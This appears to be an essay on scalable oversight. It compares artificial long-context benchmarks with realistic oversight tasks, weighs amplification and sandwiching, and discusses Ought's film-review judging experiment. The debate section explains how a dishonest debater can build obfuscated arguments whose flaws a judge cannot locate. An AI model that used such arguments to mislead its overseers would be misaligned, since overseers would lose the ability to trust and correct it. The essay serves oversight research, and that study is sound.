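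Some questions need much longer notes. An exact count of distinct items can take a million bits if there are a million possible kinds. If a model's vocabulary has 130,000 tokens, 16,000 tokens of notes can hold only about 270,000 bits, so the notes can't fit in the window. The model could still save them in a file and look things up later. Belcak and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that watches coin tosses and may have to recall any one of them. A searchable record of every toss keeps working after notes of a fixed size have failed.

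In pointer chasing, a model that can jump to any entry follows a chain of k steps with k lookups and hardly any notes. If it has to read the table once from start to end, it may pass an entry before learning that the chain goes there, so its notes have to cover much of the table. The same happens in the two-worker problem when the wrong worker speaks first, and jumping back helps in the same way as another round of conversation.

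### When a script does the whole task

A model that moves its window and keeps notes still has to read the input piece by piece. If it can also run code on the input, it may not have to read much of it at all. Suppose the variable `text` contains the eight slips from the first section, written as 1→5, 2→7 and so on. This script follows the chain four steps from slip 3:

```python
import re

table = dict(re.findall(r"(\d+)→(\d+)", text))
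x = "3"
for step in range(4):
    x = table[x]
print(x)
```

It prints 1, the right answer. With a million slips and a thousand steps, only the `3` and the `4` would have to change. Finding the ten most common words in a text is even shorter:

```python
from collections import Counter

print(Counter(text.split()).most_common(10))
```

To write either script, a model needs only the question and a line or two of the input. The designer can make the window as small as they like, and no window will reveal the answer to the model, but the computer that runs the script still goes through the entire input. The window doesn't limit the computer, although the computer can't judge what a sentence means. The same is true of a search command, which scans the whole file and returns only the matching lines.

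The script also removes the difficulty of doing many steps in order. A group of workers would need a round of messages for each link. The script also needs a step for each link, but each step takes about a millionth of a second or less and almost never fails. If a model with a code tool answers correctly, the experimenter learns that it can write a few lines of code, but learns little about whether bounded workers can combine what they know.

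Writing puzzles in prose makes them somewhat harder to solve with code, but less so than it seems. If a program generated the clues from a few templates, another program can parse them. For example, a model that has seen a few of BABILong's facts could write a script that collects every sentence about Mary and works out where she went.

### Countermeasures

The most direct defence is to make every item require judgment, as OOLONG does by hiding the labels. But Qwen3-Coder's use of keywords shows that hiding labels is not always enough. A designer can check by running the best keyword script they can write on the test. If the script gets 40%, a team that gets 45% has shown little judgment. As with OOLONG, requiring judgment also makes the answer key less certain.

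Another defence is to use clues that don't share words with the question or with each other, as NoLiMa does. CTC-Bench, a newer collection that Zhang and colleagues used in their harness experiments, has several tasks of this kind. In one, the reader gets two shuffled lists of sentences from medical abstracts and has to find the sentences that have no counterpart in the other list. The matching sentences are paraphrases rather than exact copies, so a script can't pair them by comparing text, and the reader has to recognise when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. As long as every paraphrase is accurate, the designer still knows the answer, because the program removed the missing sentences.

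A second CTC-Bench task is to find pairs of medical claims that contradict each other, hidden among about a million tokens of other claims. OOLONG-Pairs leaves out this kind of pairwise question. This task also needs careful design, because if the designer makes a contradiction by changing a word or two in an existing claim, a script can find the pair by looking for nearly identical sentences.

Across five CTC-Bench tasks, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 7.9 when it read the whole input, 12.4 with code but no sub-calls, and 19.1 in the recursive harness. With the targeted training described above, it averaged 39.8. Scripts alone don't solve these tasks, and models that delegate the reading still fail at most of them.

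The last option is to restrict the tools. An experimenter who wants to study how bounded workers communicate can take away code and search and let each worker open only its assigned window. Limiting message length also stops one worker from forwarding its whole window to another. There is hardly any alternative for pointer chasing, because making the links harder to read adds errors of judgment to a task meant to isolate the order of the steps. But the systems people use have these tools, so a group that fails without them might do fine in practice.

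A milder restriction for counting tasks is to let programs work on the workers' reports but not on the input itself. Models then have to read and label every item. A wrong total must come from a wrong label or a bad choice of what to report, and the experimenter can tell which by comparing the reports with the answer key.

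## Do results on artificial tasks carry over to the judgments oversight needs?

When a group fails at an artificial task, the experimenter can usually find out why. The program that generated the input also supplies the right answer to every sub-question, so the experimenter can trace a wrong total to the worker who miscounted or the report that left something out. Ought could not trace failures this way after its relay experiment.

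Artificial tasks also let the designer change one kind of difficulty at a time. Zhou and colleagues, for example, could lengthen a problem without adding to the arithmetic it required. By contrast, a test built from natural texts is hard to lengthen once it exists, according to Goldman and colleagues. They also note that varied, coherent texts are scarce at the lengths models can now read, which are comparable to that of the *Odyssey*.

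A program can write a new input for every test, so a model can't have memorised the answers, but researchers who use natural text have to check for memorisation. The second part of OOLONG uses transcripts of a popular role-playing show whose fans publish statistics about each episode, so models may have seen the answers in training. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues asked three models 100 of the questions without showing them the transcripts. The best run got six right, which the researchers attribute to guessing. This suggests that those models hadn't memorised the answers, but a later model would need a new check.

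Proofs about artificial tasks can apply to real ones. Suppose two railway departments hold the records for alternate links in a long chain of diversions, and someone asks where a train will end up if a tunnel closes. Answering this is a pointer chase. If the records are large enough, the departments must either exchange about one message per link or send much longer messages, no matter how skilled their staff are.

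The objection is that an overseer's questions rarely look like this.

### Comparing two transit designs

As an example of a realistic task for their method, Christiano and colleagues describe choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Human judgment may be far from optimal, and results take ten years to arrive. The overseer, H, instead asks copies of the model X which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. These questions divide into smaller ones. For example, a design's usefulness depends on which passengers it would serve badly, how many people would travel, and how often the service would break down.

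Nobody knows beforehand whether splitting the transit question into cost and usefulness will work well, whereas halving the power in permutation powering always gives the right answer. Maintenance costs depend on how many people travel, which belongs under usefulness, and the number of travellers depends on fares, which may depend on costs. Workers who consider cost and usefulness separately could all give sensible answers and still miss these dependencies. Shin and colleagues' faulty rule for finding runs of symbols had a similar gap, but they could see the errors because they had the right answers.

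A designer can reproduce some of this difficulty by not telling the workers how to divide an artificial task. Xu and colleagues, for example, had a model work out what each worker should report about a list of numbers. Most of the other experiments supplied the decomposition, though artificial tasks don't require this.

In the 2018 experiment, H's primitive questions always got correct answers. The smallest questions in the transit example ask for estimates, which can be wrong, such as how often the service will be unavailable. An experimenter could imitate this by making the program answer wrongly 5% of the time. But random errors tend to cancel out when several workers answer the same question, whereas planners who all underestimate building costs will agree on a wrong figure.

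Other questions are about what matters, so two overseers can agree on every fact and still answer them differently. Suppose design A saves 10,000 commuters five minutes a day each, and design B saves 1,000 wheelchair users thirty minutes a day each. An overseer who weights everyone's time equally would prefer A, which saves 50,000 minutes a day to B's 30,000. An overseer who gives a wheelchair user's time twice the weight would prefer B, by 60,000 to 50,000.

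Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgments from the way H combines the answers. They say that without an external measure of quality, the decomposition can define the task. In artificial tasks, by contrast, the right answer exists before anyone divides the question, so a decomposition can be wrong. A program could include the weights in the input and check whether the workers apply them. That would test whether values are preserved through layers of workers, but not whether they were the right values.

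### Why real tasks might divide anyway

Christiano and colleagues list their simplifications. They replaced the human with fixed rules, chose tasks a program can solve, and trained X to copy answers, although they expect many applications to need a learned measure of how good an answer is. They also started with training questions that already covered all the sub-questions. This is easy in permutation powering, because halving the exponent gives another question of the same kind. But a question about transit might lead to sub-questions about interest rates, landscape and waiting times, and the designer would have to make sure X trained on all of them.

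They still think the method will probably work on real tasks. Their main argument is that organisations often do much better than individuals, and that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies have no conflicting interests, because each one trains only to solve the problem it receives. They can also work one after another, so tasks that are hard to do in parallel are not a serious obstacle. On this view, the long sequence of steps in a pointer chase makes training slower but does not prevent it.

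The argument also requires the team to do only somewhat better than one copy of X. But the team has to do this again at each stage of training, and without known answers it is hard to tell when it has stopped doing so. The comparison with organisations is also imperfect, because employees can spend years learning about a project and talk to whomever they like, while a bounded worker sees one question and a few pages. Success in organisations is therefore better evidence that people can divide work than that they can divide it into pieces this small.

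### Researchers who start from realistic tasks

Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* distinguishes closed tasks from open-ended ones. In a closed task, such as persuading Bob to buy a book, success is easy to check. In an open-ended task, such as finding a book that will help Bob, working out what success means is part of the job. Ought wanted to study open-ended tasks because machine learning already does well where success is easy to measure. Its example of the danger is a news feed that keeps people scrolling because time on the page is easier to measure than value to the reader.

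Ought began with reading-comprehension questions that had right and wrong answers, "for the sake of simplicity". In one, experts read an article about Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. A judge who had not read the article then had to decide whether the plan could have worked. Ought intended to make the questions more subjective later.

Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) argues more broadly for realistic tasks. It proposes working on tasks where a model may already know more than its supervisors, such as giving medical advice. The supervisors try to get the best out of the model, and more knowledgeable experts judge the results. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the supervisors and that of the experts.

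Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People used an unreliable chat model to help answer specialist exam questions and questions about stories they did not have time to read in full. They did better than both the model alone and people without it. The reading task resembles those in the earlier sections, because time limits how much of the text each person can see.

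Researchers who used sandwiching still needed right answers, but they got them from experts or from people who had read the whole text, not from a program. This works only while somebody can judge the result, so sandwiching also doesn't cover the tasks for which people want oversight methods.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought (2020) tested a group of bounded judges on arguments about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert was at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

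The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence. At least four judges assessed each step, and the group accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

The claims gave little away by themselves. Participants who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 reviews. Ought then compared arguments with a single step, from quotations straight to the claim, with arguments on two levels, which had about four steps on average:

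| | One step | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Correct overall | 65% | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method works, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. If Ought had accepted a claim only when the median estimate was at least 75%, the score for two-level arguments would have fallen to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought's staff also wrote the claims and were told to choose ones that suited two-level arguments. The results do not show that the second level helped.

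When every step must pass, judges are more likely to reject a valid argument the longer it is. If they accept each valid step independently and with the same probability, accepting 42% of the true claims means accepting about 81% of the valid steps. Ought hoped to move on to arguments with five levels. With the same amount of branching, these would have about 150 steps, so judges who accepted 99% of valid steps would accept only about a fifth of valid arguments.

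An artificial task could have revealed that problem, since parity and long chains are fragile in the same way. But the judges' mistakes had more to do with natural language. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", meaning immature adults. Other details made this clear, such as one of them being a college graduate, but these details were too scattered to fit into a short rebuttal.

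In the coat puzzle, a worker with one window knows they can't name the thief, but the judges here had reason to feel fairly sure of something false. An excerpt picked by someone arguing for a conclusion can make a careful reader's guess worse on average, while one picked at random should not.

Judges also had trouble noticing missing support. Ought examined nine false claims that the group accepted under one way of combining the estimates. For eight of them, judges had overlooked that part of the claim had no support. The second expert could answer only with quotations from the review, which cannot show that something is absent from it.

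The group rejected some true claims when the evidence was spread too thinly. One review, for example, describes in a single paragraph how a film's heroine deals with an old racist at work, a driver whose truck belches smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is favorable to the film, but no single sentence reveals much about its quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence like this contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims.

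Some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the answer key. Ought judged that three of the nine accepted claims were not necessarily false, and that the truth of five of the twelve rejected claims was ambiguous. The judges also disagreed widely with each other about the same steps, and on average they tended to believe claims, even false ones. Averaging more of their estimates would not have removed that shared bias. Ought's suggestions for a future experiment included starting with a simpler task, such as judging arguments about arithmetic.

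### When somebody wants to mislead the judge

Nobody was trying to mislead H in the 2018 experiment. In Ought's experiment, experts argued for false claims because their role required it, whereas a model might do so because a plausible wrong answer gets a better score.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, studied this problem with human debaters. In a debate, two experts defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped the honest debater could always lead the judge to a flaw in the other's argument, however long that argument was.

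This works well for a pointer chase. Suppose the chain has 1,024 steps, the honest debater says it ends at entry 1, and the dishonest one says it ends at entry 7. The judge asks both where the chain is after 512 steps. If they disagree, the false step is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. After ten such questions, one link remains, which the judge can look up.

The method relies on the honest debater knowing every intermediate answer. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal flaw that neither side can locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Their example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to have prime factors, though nobody has published them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an honest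 debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number.

The same trick can work without large numbers. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that would probably be true if their answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it, use it to support their answer, and repeat. Eventually they have assumed enough false claims to defend almost anything, without knowing which claims are false. Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string.

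The judge can't easily detect a flaw in a long argument by sampling its steps. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 50 steps at random finds the flaw 5% of the time. The honest debater can insist that there is a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano think this problem could be an important limit on both debate and iterated amplification. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that long arguments are hard to avoid because a computation that is short for an AI may become infeasibly long in a form people can judge. Theorists have since designed debate rules that avoid the problem under certain assumptions.

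Artificial tasks could include arguments with flaws that neither debater can find. If a program generates a number by multiplying two large primes, the experimenter has the factors even if neither debater can find them, and so can see whether the judge was fooled. Barnes and Christiano warn that factoring is too easy to recognise, because a judge may see that it is much harder than checking the honest side's proof. A good test would need flaws that are equally hard to find but whose difficulty is less obvious to the judge. Flaws in pointer chases and ballot counts are not this hard to find, because anyone with the whole input can check each step.

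### Comparing scores on artificial and natural text

Direct evidence on transfer mostly comes from tests of single models. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested dozens of models on artificial tasks and on applications such as summarising, and reported that tests like the needle in a haystack did not reliably predict performance on the applications. This is not surprising, because a needle test requires so little of the input.

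OOLONG allows a closer comparison, because both of its parts involve counting over a long text. The natural part uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, in which players improvise a story in sessions of four or five hours. The questions are about dice rolls and spells, and the answers come from fans who counted them by hand. A program can't get the answers by having a model label each line and then adding up the labels, because players discuss one spell over many lines, return to it later or change what happened.

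These are some of the scores at similar lengths, out of 100:

| Model | Synthetic part, 64K tokens | Transcripts, 55K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 65 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 48 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0 | 38 |

Bertsch and colleagues tested 20 models on both parts. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.75, where 1 would mean the models came in the same order and about 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. Among the eleven models that scored above 40 on the transcripts, the correlation is 0.59. Some of this drop is expected, because models of similar ability are harder to rank. Still, the synthetic part separates strong models from weak ones better than it ranks the strong ones.

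Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which often ran out of space for reasoning on the synthetic part. The correlation for the other 18 models is 0.87. Much of Llama-3-8B's score of 24 on the synthetic part may be luck, because random answers also earn points there.

Results do not always carry over even between two artificial tests. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, the test with repeated requests for similar poems, but much worse than the older GPT-5 on OOLONG's synthetic part, largely because it declined to answer many questions.

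These comparisons rank models, whereas oversight experiments usually compare ways of organising the work. There is less evidence on whether the best method for an artificial task is also the best for a natural one, and some of it is discouraging. On RULER and BABILong, Belcak and colleagues found that searching a text and reading only selected passages worked better than reading all of it. On the *Critical Role* transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 16 points lower with a search tool and code than when it read a single transcript directly, and 18 points lower when there were two transcripts. Their system was simple and limited to five steps, so a better one might have done well. Still, someone relying only on the artificial tests could have chosen the worse method for the transcripts.

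Evidence about training is also limited. In the harness experiments by Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, training on artificial tasks improved a model's results on difficult tests most when Claude Opus 5.5 had designed the tasks so that the same programs would solve both the tasks and the tests. This suggests that practice on an artificial task helps when the task breaks down into parts in the same way as the real one, so the designer has to know how the real task breaks down.

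### When a failure or a success is informative

A common reply to the objection is that artificial tasks test a necessary condition. A group that can't add up ballots or follow a chain of slips can hardly be ready to judge a transit system. On this view, a method that fails the tasks can be ruled out, even though passing them proves little.

Failing a synthetic task does not always rule a method out. DeepSeek-R1 scored lower on the synthetic part of OOLONG than random answers would, yet on the transcripts it did better than OpenAI's o4-mini, which had scored far higher on the synthetic part. DeepSeek-R1 failed the synthetic part because it tried to label thousands of items one by one, which it did not do on the transcripts. A failure therefore counts against a method only if its cause would also be present in the real task. For example, a group that loses information because its reports are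 too short will probably lose it in a design review as well, but a group that runs out of space while copying random identifiers may not have that problem in a review.

Failing an artificial task can still be more informative than passing it. Suppose 90% of the groups that could handle a real task would pass the artificial one, as would 50% of the groups that could not. If a group starts with a 50% chance of being able to handle the real task, a failure lowers that chance to 17%, while a success raises it to only 64%. A success is even weaker evidence if a short script can pass the test without the intended reasoning.

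Success on an artificial task is more informative when the same group fails a matching real task. Suppose a group can combine twenty planted facts from a long report but can't combine twenty real considerations from an equally long one. The number of pieces and the distance between them can't fully explain the failure, so the experimenter can look at how the workers judged each piece and whether they asked the right questions. The artificial task serves as a control, so it doesn't have to resemble real oversight in every way.

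### Real items under an artificial question

OOLONG's synthetic part falls between artificial and natural tasks, because its items come from real messages and reviews but a program computes the answers. The judgments are deliberately easy. Bertsch and colleagues chose collections they could easily label themselves, reduced some sets of labels to positive and negative, and filtered out doubtful items. This makes the answers more certain but the test less like oversight, where the disputed items may matter most. In Ought's experiment, where the judgments were harder, people disagreed about individual steps and the answer key came into question.

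An experimenter could keep some of the disputed items and record how experts disagreed about them. The right answer to a counting question would then be a range, and a group would fail only if its total fell outside that range. Scoring would be somewhat less precise, but the judgments would be more like those oversight needs.

An experimenter could also plant a flaw in a real document, for example by changing one capacity figure in a transit proposal so that a station can't handle the passengers the proposal sends there. The experimenter wouldn't tell the workers how to divide the document or what kind of flaw to look for, but would know where the flaw was and which passages revealed it. The answer key would be incomplete, because a real proposal may have other flaws, and a worker who reports one of those is not wrong. The experimenter could count how often groups find the planted flaw, but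 would need experts to judge everything else they report.

Both versions could test whether a group gives its overseer the facts needed to weigh a commuter's five minutes against a wheelchair user's thirty, though neither can determine how to weigh them.
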